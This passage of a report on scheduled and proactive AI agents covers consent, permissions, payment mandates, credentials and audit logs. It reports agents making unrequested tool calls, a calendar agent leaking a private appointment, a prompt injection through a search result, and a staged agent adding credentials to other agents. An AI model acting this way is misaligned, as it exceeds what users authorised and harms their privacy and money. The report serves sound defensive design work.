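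It is tempting to put these results beside those for unrequested action and conclude that a request makes an agent several times safer. The tests can't show that:

- Pei and colleagues relied on people's verdicts about whole responses, while Zhang and colleagues counted calls against a list.
- The models differ. Zhang and colleagues tested none from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.
- The extra calls in *OverAct* mostly expose private data, whereas some of the excessive actions in *HALO* sent messages or spent money.
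- The extra calls are themselves model-initiated, even though a person started the run.

The comparison between wordings is more reliable because only the request changed, while the models, tools and tasks stayed the same. It shows that a precise request prevents many unneeded calls. Testing the effect of having no request would require giving the same agents the same accounts and jobs, with a person asking for the job in only half the cases.

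### Frequent checks and rare needs

Another problem for an agent that wakes itself up is that most of the time nothing needs doing. OpenClaw's heartbeat, for instance, triggers a check every half hour, or 48 a day. Suppose action is needed at 5% of those checks, and the agent has 90% *sensitivity* (it acts in 90% of the cases where it should) and 90% *specificity* (it does nothing in 90% of the cases where it shouldn't act).

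The user then has 2.4 real needs a day, and the agent acts on about 2.2 of them. It also acts at 10% of the other 45.6 checks, which adds about 4.6 wrong actions. An agent that is right 90% of the time in both kinds of case therefore takes about twice as many wrong actions as right ones. When it acts, the chance that the user wants the action is only 32%, which is below even the reminder's threshold of 0.5.

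The result depends heavily on how common real needs are and how well the agent holds back. The table keeps sensitivity at 90% and the number of checks at 48:

| Checks with a real need | Specificity | Right actions a day | Wrong actions a day | Share of actions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 8% |
| 5% | 76% | 2.2 | 10.9 | 16% |
| 5% | 90% | 2.2 | 4.6 | 32% |
| 5% | 99.5% | 2.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
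| 25% | 90% | 10.8 | 3.6 | 75% |

The 76% corresponds to GPT-5.1's false-action rate in the timetable test. If payments have a threshold of 0.9 and real needs arise at 5% of checks, the agent would need a specificity of about 99.5% to justify making them. A developer can gain more by improving restraint than sensitivity, since even perfect sensitivity would add only about one right action every four days.

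The 5% is an assumption, and the true figure varies with the person and the hour. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, and found that about 25.3% of 28,528 events involved an AI system. That resembles the last row of the table, where most actions are right. But these people were at their computers and chose to use AI, and they might not have wanted it to start by itself. At 3 a.m. the share of checks that find a real need is probably far lower. The AI use also came in bursts, so a fixed timer will make many checks between them.

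Some agents check much more often than every half hour. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, describe a desktop demo that checks every 15 seconds by default. In their own tests on recorded desktop activity, the small model Qwen3-8B caught 99% of the occasions for help, but only 15% of its suggestions were right. When they added a small separate program to decide when to run the model and point it to relevant files, 57% of its suggestions were right, and it still caught 97% of the occasions.

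Such figures depend on the test method. When Fu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark, ProactiveBench, with different instructions and a different way of judging the answers, 73% of its suggestions were right. A product's advertised accuracy therefore means little without knowing the instructions, how the answers were judged, and how often the right choice was to do nothing.

### A small failure rate over a year

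A job that should run every night, such as filing the day's invoices, requires no decision about whether to start, but each run is still another chance to fail. If each run independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%. With ten such jobs, it is about 97%.

A short trial can't show that the assistant's failure rate is below 0.1%. After 30 nightly runs without a failure, the true rate could still be nearly 10% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 successful runs in a row, which is more than eight years at one run a night. An owner can collect those runs faster by testing the assistant on old invoices, provided that they resemble the new ones.

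These calculations assume that errors in different runs are independent, which is doubtful when the same saved prompt runs each time. Suppose the prompt tells the assistant to pay "everything due this week", and one supplier sends quotes that look like invoices. The assistant may mistakenly pay a quote every time that supplier sends one. A person who types the command each day can reword it after the first mistake, but a saved prompt stays the same until someone notices the problem and changes it.

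Some evidence suggests that agents repeat such errors. Zhang and colleagues varied the randomness of the models' output and found no detectable difference in how many unneeded calls the agents made. Different models also tended to choose the same unneeded tools, so having a second model do the job would not give the owner an independent chance of avoiding the error.

Chance still affects the results. When Li and colleagues repeated the timetable test on 50 cases, 8 gave different results. The messages an agent reads also change from night to night, and an attacker may choose some of them to cause a failure.

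If failures cluster, the chance of having at least one in a year is lower than 31%, but an owner who has one is likely to have many. In the extreme case, one saved prompt in a thousand fails every night and the others never fail. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, but 999 owners have no failures in a year and the other has 365. That owner would probably catch the problem by reading the first few runs carefully. Reading those runs is much less likely to catch a failure that depends on a rare kind of email, which may not arrive for months.

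### Failures that look like success

A repeated mistake lasts longer if no one can see it. The green mark on a Claude Code routine means only that the run had no infrastructure error. According to Anthropic, blocked network requests and missing connector tools show up only in the transcript.

Suppose the nightly invoice routine has to download bills from a supplier's website. By default, a routine can reach only approved internet addresses and the services it uses through connectors. If the supplier's site isn't approved, the download fails. The model may explain the problem clearly, but the session still ends normally, so the owner sees a green mark each morning until the supplier complains about an unpaid bill.

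A run in which the agent wrongly does nothing is even harder to spot. With OpenClaw's heartbeat, the user can't tell a missed need from a half hour when nothing was needed, because neither produces a message. In the example with 48 checks a day, the agent would miss a real need about once every four days. The user would probably notice the 4.6 wrong actions first and might tell the agent to act less often, which would make the misses more common.

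Silent failures also make an agent seem more reliable than it is. An owner who counts only the failures they notice may believe the failure rate is 0.1% when it is several times higher.

Anthropic advises users to describe in a routine's prompt what success looks like. This helps most if the owner can check the result without relying on the agent's report. A nightly message such as "seven invoices filed, none paid" is useful, and if it doesn't arrive, the run may have failed. But a model that misclassifies a quote as an invoice will probably repeat the error in its summary. For payments, the owner could compare the bank statement with the suppliers' statements once a week, which would catch both bills the agent missed and payments it shouldn't have made.

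## What the user has agreed to, and when

An assistant may not have permission to pay a bill even when it is right that the bill is due. That depends on what the user agreed to and how much the user knew at the time. The user may have asked for that specific payment, set a goal that a payment would serve, or given a standing permission weeks before the bill arrived.

### Three forms of consent

Suppose the owner types "pay invoice 1182 from the business account". The owner has clearly agreed to a payment, and has probably seen the bill and knows the supplier and the amount. The assistant still has to find the document, fill in the payment details and, if the supplier has sent a corrected version, decide which one the owner meant.

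A goal leaves much more for the assistant to decide. "Get us up to date with our suppliers" describes a result, which the assistant could reach by paying the bills, asking for more time or giving the owner a list of what is overdue. The owner may not have thought about any of these. If the assistant pays, it has inferred from the owner's goal that the owner would accept the payment.

With a standing permission, such as "every night, pay any supplier bill under $500", the owner approves payments before the bills exist, without knowing the facts of each one. A bill could come from a supplier the firm has stopped using, or arrive when the account is nearly empty.

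| Form of consent | What did the owner know? | What did the owner leave open? | How can the owner withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command that names the action | The bill, the supplier and usually the amount | The steps needed to make the payment | Interrupt the run before the payment goes out |
| A goal | The result they wanted | Which actions are acceptable | Stop the run or correct the assistant, if they are watching |
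| A standing permission | The kinds of bills that had arrived so far | Which bills will arrive, and what else will have changed by then | Remember that the permission exists, then change the setting |

Whether a user, a model or a scheduler starts the call, withdrawing consent affects only later calls. If a call has already sent money from an account, for example, the owner has to try to get it back.

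An instruction can also combine these forms. "Pay invoice 1182 on Friday" names the action, but the supplier might cancel the invoice on Wednesday. "Every night, sort out the invoices" is the easiest instruction to write, but it both sets a goal and gives a standing permission, so the owner knows neither what the assistant will do nor what it will find.

Even an explicit yes may cover less than the agent assumes. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. A user adds an appointment for STD treatment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment.

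The user agreed to the new time and probably expected the agent to tell the other people at the meeting. But the question didn't show what the email would contain. The agent treated consent to one action as consent to everything it did to complete the job.

Doshi and colleagues propose sorting such actions into four groups, with software outside the model enforcing the rules. For the calendar agent, the software would:

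- block emails that contain details private from the recipient
- require a notice to each attendee after a change
- allow the first such notice without asking
- ask the user whether to include private information

The invoice assistant could have similar rules. It might file documents freely, record every payment, ask before paying a new supplier, and never pay into a bank account the firm doesn't have on record. It would then ask the user only about decisions that could cause a real loss.

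In a formal model of the system, a program searched possible sequences of calls and found leaks without the rules but none with them. Doshi and colleagues haven't yet tested the rules on a working agent, and the rules depend on correct labels. If nothing marks the appointment as private, the software won't block the email. A classifier that judges each call instead can also misjudge what the user agreed to.

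### The default permissions of a routine

Claude Code's routines are a well-documented case of standing permission. A new routine includes all of the user's connectors by default. The agent can use every tool in those connectors, including tools that write or send, without asking for permission during a run. A user who wants tighter limits has to set them when creating the routine or edit it before the next run.

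Suppose the owner of the small firm has connected an email account, a document store, a team chat and a payment service over the past year, each for a different reason. The owner now creates a routine to file the day's invoices. The routine needs only the email and the documents, but it can also post in the chat and make payments unless the owner removes those connectors. The owner consents to this extra access by leaving the list of connectors unchanged, perhaps without reading it.

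Removing connectors is also a blunt way to set limits, because each connector comes with all its tools. If the email connector can send messages, an owner who keeps it so the agent can read invoices also lets the agent send email. The owner can forbid this in the routine's instruction, but an instruction is weaker than a block, as with skills reserved for the user.

Anthropic is stricter about code than about the team chat, which a routine can use unless the owner opts out. A routine can add changes only to branches (separate lines of work on the code) whose names start with *claude/*, unless the owner allows more for a particular repository. The default limits on internet access don't apply to connectors.

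There is a good case for the opposite arrangement, because a programmer can usually reverse a bad code change, while an email to a customer is very hard to take back. But a routine that lacks a connector it needs will fail, perhaps without the owner noticing. Including the tools that read and leaving out the tools that write would avoid most of both problems, but the form only lets the owner include or leave out whole connectors.

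A standing permission can come to cover more without any new decision by the owner. A folder that held only invoices in March may hold salary records by June, and the routine can read those too. A routine set to run once switches itself off afterwards. A */loop* has a seven-day limit, but Anthropic's guide describes no similar end date for a recurring routine.

### What phone users would have refused

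Phone apps raised the same problem years earlier. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) studied a version of Android that showed users an app's full list of permissions when they installed it. A user could refuse one permission only by cancelling the installation. Accepting the list let the app use those permissions at any time, even when it was not on the screen.

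In one study, 36 people used modified phones as their main phones for a week. The phones recorded 27 million requests for resources that Android protects with permissions, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Apps made 75.1% of the requests out of the user's sight, and 60% came while the screen was off.

Many of these requests were harmless, such as checks for a network connection. But about 77% of requests for sensitive permissions, such as location, text messages and browsing history, also happened out of the user's sight.

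At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots from moments when an app had used a sensitive permission, and the researchers asked whether they would have prevented it. They would have refused 35% of 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 people would have refused at least one. They were more accepting of apps they were using:

| When the app made the request | Requests judged | Share that participants would have refused |
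|---|---|---|
| The app was on the screen | 243 | 29% |
| The user was doing something else on the phone | 180 | 43% |
| The screen was off | 250 | 49.6% |

The difference between the first two rows is statistically significant. The screen-off figure is less certain because only 25 participants answered those questions, and it didn't differ significantly from the overall 35%.

In just over half of the refusals, participants thought the app didn't need the information. One couldn't see why an alarm clock needed their location. Wijesekera and colleagues point out that participants may have misunderstood what some apps needed, and might have agreed if the app had included an explanation.

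These percentages don't measure how many of an agent's background calls people would refuse, because an app may collect a user's location mainly for its developer's benefit, while an agent at least starts from the user's own instruction. The more useful finding for agents is that people object more when they aren't using the software, though the comparison is imperfect because the apps on the screen and the apps in the background didn't request exactly the same things.

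In the study, apps used sensitive permissions about once every 20 seconds, too often for Android to ask the user each time. Asking only the first time, as iPhones did then, is also unsatisfactory, because someone who lets a map app read their location while driving might be surprised that it keeps doing so with the phone in their pocket.

*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, a follow-up from 2017, suggests a middle way in which the phone would reuse an earlier answer while the circumstances stayed similar and ask again when they changed. The most useful signs of a change were which app the person was using and whether the requesting app was visible. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* goes further and recommends a separate authorization for background use.

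By that standard, an owner who approves a payment at their desk on Tuesday hasn't agreed to a similar one at 2 a.m. on Wednesday. Yet by default, routines get access to every connector on the account, including those the owner set up for conversations they would be watching.

### A click that grants the permission

Instead of asking users a separate question, software can sometimes take permission from what they are already doing. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, designed a system that does this with special buttons. For a camera, it works as follows:

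1. The operating system provides a camera button, and the app places it on its own screen.
2. The system activates the button only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least a fifth of a second. This stops an app from covering the button with a false label, or moving it under the user's finger at the last moment.
3. The user presses the button. The system accepts only input from a physical device such as a touchscreen or mouse, so the app can't fake the press.
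4. The system takes one picture and passes it to the app, which never gets general access to the camera.

The press shows both what the user wants and when. The app can't save the permission and take a picture an hour later.

A button press can't directly authorize each use when the user is away. For scheduled access, Roesner and colleagues suggest a trusted control in which the user sets a time or place, for example to back up files every 12 hours. An app that acts on a more unusual event, such as a new high score in a game, would still need permanent access. The researchers examined 100 popular Android apps and found only five that needed permanent access.

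They also found that people misunderstand standing permissions. They surveyed 186 people about an app that sends a text message after a missed call. Of these, 62% wrongly believed the app could send texts only in that situation, and 74% thought it should work that way. The owner of a routine could easily make the same mistake and assume that a routine for filing invoices can do nothing else.

Free text makes this approach harder to use for agents. Software can verify that the owner typed "get us up to date with our suppliers", but determining whether the owner agreed to a payment takes interpretation, and the model may get it wrong. Roesner and colleagues allowed voice commands, but only as fixed phrases. "Take a picture", for example, always grants the same permission, so it needs no interpretation.

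A slash command such as */deploy*, typed at the start of a message, is fairly close to a fixed phrase, but it determines only whether the skill starts, not which tool calls follow.

The approach carries over better to the end of a task. The assistant can interpret the request, find the bill and prepare the payment. The bank shows the owner a button with the supplier and the amount, and pressing it authorizes only that payment. If the assistant has misunderstood the request, the owner sees a bad suggestion before any money moves. But some agents can operate a mouse and keyboard, so the bank's software would have to reject clicks from the agent.

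Requiring the owner to press a button for each action suits making payments, sending emails and deleting files, which have a clear final step that a person can check. It doesn't suit reading, because pressing a button for every email would save the owner little effort over reading the inbox themselves. It also doesn't work while the owner is asleep, when they can only rely on limits they set beforehand.

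### Signed limits on a payment

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, has buyers approve the exact purchase when they are present and set limits in advance when they are absent. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, records consent in signed digital documents called *mandates*. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be *closed*, authorizing one final purchase, or *open*, setting limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet.

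When the buyer is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs it to confirm the items and the price. A trusted screen then shows the buyer the final purchase. The buyer approves it, for instance with a fingerprint, and this produces the signed closed mandates.

When the buyer will be absent, the trusted screen shows the limits instead, and the buyer's approval produces signed open mandates. When the agent later finds something within those limits, it signs the closed mandates with its own digital key.

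| | Buyer present | Buyer absent |
|---|---|---|
| What does the buyer approve? | The final basket and payment | Limits on a future basket and payment |
| Who signs the closed mandates? | The buyer, or a trusted company on the buyer's behalf | The agent |
| What do the merchant and the payment companies check? | That the approval is genuine and matches the purchase | The same, and that the purchase is within the limits |

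The checks have to run in ordinary code because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The trusted screen can't rely on a language model either, since a model could misdescribe a purchase to the person approving it.

In AP2, the buyer's signature can come from a key the buyer holds or from a trusted company that provides agents. In the second case, the merchant relies on the company to have shown the buyer the right screen and recorded the answer correctly.

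AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits that an open payment mandate can carry:

- which merchants the agent may pay
- which cards or accounts it may use, and which companies may handle the transfer
- the minimum and maximum for each payment
- a total budget
- how often the agent may reuse the mandate, and how many times
- the dates on which payment may take place

It can also tie the payment to a particular open checkout mandate, which lists acceptable merchants and items. The owner in the invoice example might allow payments from the business card to three suppliers until the end of the month, up to $500 per bill and $2,000 in total. The suppliers would have to support AP2, since the protocol needs a basket signed by the merchant and can't work from an ordinary emailed invoice.

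These limits take some care to set. If the owner chooses "weekly" for repeated payments, the mandate won't cover two bills that arrive two days apart. A developer could also confuse dollars with cents and set a limit a hundred times too high or too low. The AP2 page on payment mandates defines the maximum for each payment as a whole number of cents, but its short example gives 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars.

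Correct limits can still allow a bad payment. If a supplier bills the firm twice for the same $300 order, both payments could fit the owner's mandate. The mandate would prove that the owner allowed payments of that kind, but not that the owner wanted the second one. AP2's signed records are meant to serve as evidence in a dispute, but who bears the loss is a legal matter.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" among its principles. The agent still has to infer what the buyer wants, because it drafts the mandates from the buyer's request, but it does this before the buyer signs. The agent must repeat back what it expects to buy, and the buyer can correct it before leaving.

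Some wishes are hard to turn into limits that software can check. In one of AP2's examples, a buyer wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but version 0.2 has no standard limit for "close to the main stage". The agent could list acceptable tickets by their product codes, if it knows them before the tickets go on sale. Developers can also define new kinds of limit. If the merchant isn't sure it can meet the request, it can require the buyer to come back and confirm, so that the buyer is present for the purchase.

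The industry is still working on these rules. In *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google announced that it was handing AP2 to the alliance, which is best known for passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) has also received a related framework from Mastercard and set up a working group whose tasks include drawing clear boundaries between user-initiated and agent-initiated actions.

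EMVCo, which manages the chip card standard, is developing a way for companies involved in a card payment to see what the consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still had no reliable way to confirm who or what was behind an agent's transaction.

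### Narrow permissions and convenience

AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish the task, and the mandate in its worked example expires after an hour. Narrow, expiring permissions limit the damage when something goes wrong. If the assistant starts paying fraudulent bills, a $2,000 monthly budget caps the loss at that amount until the owner renews it, whereas an assistant with no budget could empty the account. An expiry date also protects owners who forget they gave permission.

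The reply is that people use agents to avoid making these decisions repeatedly. If a mandate lasts an hour, an owner who wants bills paid at 2 a.m. has to stay up to sign one every night. If the mandate covers only three suppliers, the assistant can't pay a fourth, and the firm may owe a late fee. Frequent renewals could also make the owner less safe, because people who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

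This objection is strong against very short permissions, but weaker against narrow ones. A spending cap takes none of the owner's time until a bill exceeds it. A year-long permission to pay the same rent to the same landlord each month leaves the agent very little discretion, while an agent with full access to the bank account could do far more harm in one night. AP2 also allows long permissions, and its example of a repeating payment runs monthly for up to 12 payments.

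The owner could also let routine payments go through and have the assistant ask only when something changes, as the 2017 Android paper suggested for phones. A new supplier, different bank details or an unusually large amount would be good reasons to ask. If the firm gets 60 bills a month and three are unusual, the owner answers three questions instead of 60. The assistant can prepare those three payments overnight and leave them for the owner to approve in the morning.

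Expiry would cause less trouble if the software warned the owner beforehand. Roesner and colleagues suggested that a phone could remind people about an app's continuing access when they hadn't used the app for a while. For the invoice assistant, a useful reminder would arrive a few days before the permission ends and list the payments made under it. The owner could then check those payments before renewing, and bills wouldn't go unpaid because the owner had missed the expiry date.

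A routine runs without stopping for questions, and its owner can't set a spending limit. An owner who uses one for invoices can get much of the protection those features would give by removing the payment connector and having the routine list the bills to pay. The owner then approves the payments in the bank's app, which takes a few minutes each morning.

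## Whose account the call uses and what the log shows

Even after the owner has agreed to a payment, the assistant needs a credential to make it, such as a password or an access token (a temporary digital pass tied to an account and a list of permissions). Email services and document stores also require one. The credential determines what the call can reach and whose name appears in the service's records.

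If a credential is missing while the owner is at the keyboard, the software can show a sign-in page, but nobody is there to fill it in during an unattended run at 2 a.m. Agents in Microsoft's identity system can't start a sign-in. According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, an agent that acts for a user must receive that user's token from another application. Microsoft also supports refresh tokens, which let an agent obtain new access tokens after the user has left. An unattended run therefore relies on access that someone arranged earlier.

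So far, the owner has both built the invoice assistant and been its only user. Suppose the owner now shares it with five employees. The assistant could use the owner's credentials for everyone, because the owner built it. It could store each employee's credentials and use those of whoever it is working for. Or it could have its own account, with permissions that the owner chooses.

### The author's credentials in Copilot Studio

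Event triggers in Microsoft's Copilot Studio were built around the author's credentials. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* and the company's overview of triggers describe a setup that works like this:

1. The author chooses an event, such as an email arriving, and signs in to the service where it happens. The trigger can respond only to events that the author has permission to see.
2. The author gives the agent some actions. If the agent is to run unattended, every action that needs a login must use the author's credentials too.
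3. When the author goes to publish the agent, Copilot Studio shows a warning about those credentials.
4. The published agent then runs on the author's credentials. Colleagues who can use it may be able to reach the same data and systems through it.

Microsoft's warning is blunt about the last step. People without their own authorization may gain "the ability to access data and systems they shouldn't".

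An agent can also expose data without anyone requesting it. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that copies information from incoming emails into a database table. People who can read the table but not the inbox may then see things the sender meant only for the agent's author. Microsoft advises authors to narrow the events that set off the trigger, test what information the agent outputs, and instruct the agent on how to handle it. Narrowing the trigger is the most dependable of these, since the model might not follow an instruction.

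### The confused deputy

Security researchers call this a *confused deputy* problem, in which someone gets a program to use its legitimate authority for an unintended purpose. Suppose the firm's document store has a folder of invoices and a folder of salaries, and the assistant uses the owner's login. A salesperson asks the assistant what everyone earned last month. The salesperson is allowed to use the assistant, and the owner's login can open the salary folder, so the document store returns the file. Every permission check has worked as designed, yet the salesperson has read a file they could not have opened directly.

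An outsider can exploit the same weakness through something the agent reads. In an example from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, but the search result also contains a request to send a copy to an attacker. The agent can't ignore the search result, because it needs the file's location. The paper's proposed system, SARA, separates what prompted an action from what authorized it. The search result may supply the location of a file the user asked for, but it can't add a recipient. In the four main test settings, at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded against SARA.

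Using the salesperson's own credentials would stop the salary leak, because the document store would check the salesperson's permissions. It would protect much less against the malicious search result. If the user is allowed to email the report to anyone, the agent can use the user's valid credentials to send it to the attacker.

### Triggers that use the end user's credentials

Microsoft has announced triggers of this kind for Copilot Studio. In a notice republished by the IT company itelio, Microsoft scheduled a public preview to start on 30 July 2026. The preview lets authors share unattended agents that run with each user's credentials.

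An earlier Microsoft notice, reproduced in D365Hub's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation*, describes how sharing was meant to work. After the author publishes and shares the agent, each user gets a prompt to configure and enable it, and the agent acts for them only once they have done so. This is better for both consent and access, because each person at least knows that an agent is using their account.

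The feature is very late. cloudscout.one's copy of the earlier notice gives a release date of 2 June 2025, and Microsoft later listed it for August 2025. The most recent update, Microsoft's roadmap entry *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026), published on 20 July, lists sharing of these agents as still in development, with a preview planned for August 2026 and general release for January 2027. Microsoft's instructions for adding a trigger still give the author's account as the only option.

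Existing triggers also work as before, so an agent built last year will keep using its author's credentials until someone changes it. A second notice on itelio says that from 25 August 2026 administrators can block author-provided credentials for all of an agent's tools. The block is off by default. An administrator who turns it on before users have connected their own accounts will probably stop some overnight runs, since the agent will have no login to use.

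### A person's name or the agent's own

Claude Code's routines avoid part of the sharing problem because each one belongs to one person and can't be shared with teammates. Anthropic says anything a routine does through that person's connected accounts appears under their name. Code changes carry their GitHub name, and Slack messages and support tickets come from their linked accounts.

This can mislead everyone else. If a routine posts "the refund is approved" in the team chat at 2 a.m., a colleague may reasonably assume the owner made the decision, and then pay the customer. An owner can reduce the risk by having the routine label its messages, though this depends on the model adding the label each time.

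In Claude Tag, Anthropic's product for team chat channels, Claude works under an identity that belongs to the whole organization, so nobody will mistake its messages for a colleague's. But Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields in exported activity data to find out who asked Claude to do something.

With Microsoft's separate *agent identities*, a company can record both the agent and the person. An agent identity is an account for an agent in Entra, the directory where Microsoft's business customers manage their users. When the agent works for a signed-in user, Microsoft issues a token with the user as its *subject* and the agent as its *actor*. When the agent works on its own behalf, the agent is the subject. The identity can also have a *sponsor*, a person or group the company holds accountable for the agent, although that doesn't settle who is legally liable.

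Microsoft recommends this kind of authentication for scheduled tasks and monitoring. For systems that accept only user accounts, the agent can also have a user account, with its own mailbox, for example. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) began a preview that lets administrators give agents their own roles in Dataverse, its business database, and track their actions there.

Giving the assistant its own account doesn't by itself prevent a confused deputy. If the invoice assistant's account can open the salary folder and every employee can question the assistant, the salesperson can still see the salaries. But the owner can leave that folder out of the assistant's permissions, which isn't possible when the assistant uses the owner's login.

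An agent that has an identity also doesn't necessarily use it for every call. Copilot Studio began creating identities automatically for all new agents on 18 March 2026, according to Microsoft. But Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that only agents running in Teams use them end to end. Elsewhere, connector calls still use the older login system. An administrator can see the agent's permissions in the directory and set conditions on them, such as allowing access only from certain networks, but outside Teams those conditions have no effect on connector calls.

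### What a log needs to contain

Suppose the owner looks at the bank statement on Monday and finds an unexpected payment of $900. To work out how it happened, the owner needs to know what started the run, who wrote the instruction and when, which call the model chose, whose credentials it used, and who approved it. A complete log would contain these answers for the four versions of the invoice assistant:

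| | Typed command | Question about the inbox | Every night at 2 a.m. | When an email arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What started the run? | The owner's message | The owner's message | The clock, under a schedule the owner set in March | An email, with its sender and time |
| Who wrote the instruction, and when? | The owner, just before the run | The owner, just before the run, without mentioning payment | The owner, in March | The owner, in March; the sender wrote the email it is applied to |
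| Which call did the model choose? | File invoice 1182 | Pay invoice 1182 | Pay invoice 1182 | Pay invoice 1182 |
| Whose credentials did it use? | The owner's, for the document store | The owner's, for the bank | The owner's, stored | The owner's, stored |
| Who approved it? | The owner, by giving the command | The owner at a prompt, a standing permission, or nobody | A standing permission from March, or nobody | A standing permission from March, or nobody |

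The bank's records may be identical for the three payments, since each is a transfer from the owner's account to the same supplier. The differences are all on the agent's side, so the owner can see them only if the agent's software saved them.

The log should also keep the exact wording of the instruction at the time of the run. If the owner changed "file the invoices" to "sort out the invoices" in April, an investigator can't rely on the current text to explain a run in March. This is harder in Copilot Studio, because an author can put instructions both in the agent's settings and in the message that a trigger sends. Microsoft warns that conflicts between the two can cause errors or unexpected results, so the investigator would need both sets.

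### What current logs leave out

Microsoft's logs already contain several of these answers, but not in one place. *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes an incident Graeber staged in May 2026, in which an agent acting for a user emailed an outside executive with the subject "Here is your invoice". The audit record from Microsoft's email system named the agent and the user, and gave the time, recipient and subject. The record had no field for what had started the agent, what instruction the agent was following or whether anyone had approved the email.

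Graeber had to piece together other details from separate logs. The internet address in the record belonged to Microsoft, and Graeber found the real one by matching the record to a second log. A third log covered the agent's sign-in, but Graeber had to infer from two fields together that the agent was acting for a person. Another log showed that the user had given consent about 20 minutes before the email. That consent let the agent act on the user's behalf in general, and the user may never have seen this message. It wouldn't have been among their sent emails either, because the request had turned off the saved copy.

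An agent acting on its own was harder to identify. In another staged case, Graeber had an agent add a new password to the template for a different group of agents, which could have let an attacker take them over. Microsoft tells investigators to look for agents by checking the *agentType* field, where any value other than *notAgentic* means an agent was involved. In the main audit entry for Graeber's agent, the value was *notAgentic*. An administrator searching by that field would have missed the attack, though the product was still in preview and Microsoft may have fixed this since.

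Claude Code's exported activity data makes it easier to connect a call to its cause. Its traces link each prompt to the tool calls that follow, including those made by subagents, and record how long a call waited for permission. Tracing is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, it omits the text of prompts and the details of calls unless the administrator enables those too. This protects private information, but a company can end up with a trace of a payment that shows neither the amount nor the request that led to it.

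Claude Code also records the source of each permission decision. According to Anthropic, the possible sources include temporary and permanent choices by the user, configuration settings and hooks. This distinguishes an approval someone has just given from a rule saved months ago, which few other logs do. But the fields Anthropic lists for this event don't include the date of the original rule, so the owner would have to find it elsewhere.

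According to Anthropic, Claude Code's hook for a submitted prompt also runs on turns that Claude Code starts by itself. If a company built its own log with a script that writes "user request" every time this hook runs, the log would record some of the agent's own turns as requests from a person.

Many companies would prefer one log format for agents from different suppliers. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of a widely used open standard for tracing software, defines such a format but is still in development. It covers the agent's name, ID and version, the conversation and the model, with instructions and messages optional. The web-agent company TinyFish points out that these fields let a developer find the software that failed but don't show an auditor who authorized it to act.

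| | Microsoft's email record in Graeber's test | Claude Code's activity data | OpenTelemetry's agent fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| What started the run? | No | The prompt, which may not have come from a person | No |
| Who wrote the instruction, and when? | No | The user account and time; the text is optional | The text is optional, with no field for its author |
| Which call did the model choose? | The email's recipient and subject | The tool; details are optional | The tool; details are optional |
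| Whose credentials did it use? | The user's, through the agent | The Claude user, except in Claude Tag | No; only the agent's identity |
| Who approved it? | No; general consent is in another log | The type of approval | No |

A developer can add the missing fields, since Claude Code and OpenTelemetry both accept custom ones. A scheduler could easily attach "started by: clock" and the version of the saved instruction to every run. Copilot Studio's activity page already shows an agent's triggers and its responses step by step. It is harder to get this information to the bank or email service, whose records the owner is likely to check first.

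### Authority that shrinks along a chain

The records get more complicated when the invoice assistant hands a payment to a second agent. With OAuth, the standard that many services use to let one program into an account on another, a token can already record that the payments agent is acting for the invoice assistant, which is acting for the owner. But Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that recording this chain doesn't reduce anyone's authority. Unless someone sets tighter limits, the payments agent may be able to do everything the invoice assistant could, including reading the inbox.

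Muruaga proposes that software outside the models should narrow the permissions each time one agent passes work to another. A set of permissions S has four parts: the resources R an agent may use, the actions A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X that it may not perform in one session. When an agent with permissions S₁ hands work to an agent whose role allows S₂, the second agent gets:

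S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The second agent can therefore do only what both sets allow, and it must obey the prohibitions in both. If the invoice assistant may pay suppliers A, B and C, and the payments agent's role covers B, C and D, the payments agent can pay only B and C on this job. Limits on things like cost and irreversible actions can only get tighter along the chain.

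Muruaga's system prohibits some combinations of actions because they can cause harm even when each action is permitted on its own. For example, an assistant may need to read confidential documents and send outside emails, but doing both in one session could leak a document. The system tracks earlier actions and blocks the one that would complete a prohibited combination. It also refuses any action it can't record, which would prevent many of the gaps in current logs.

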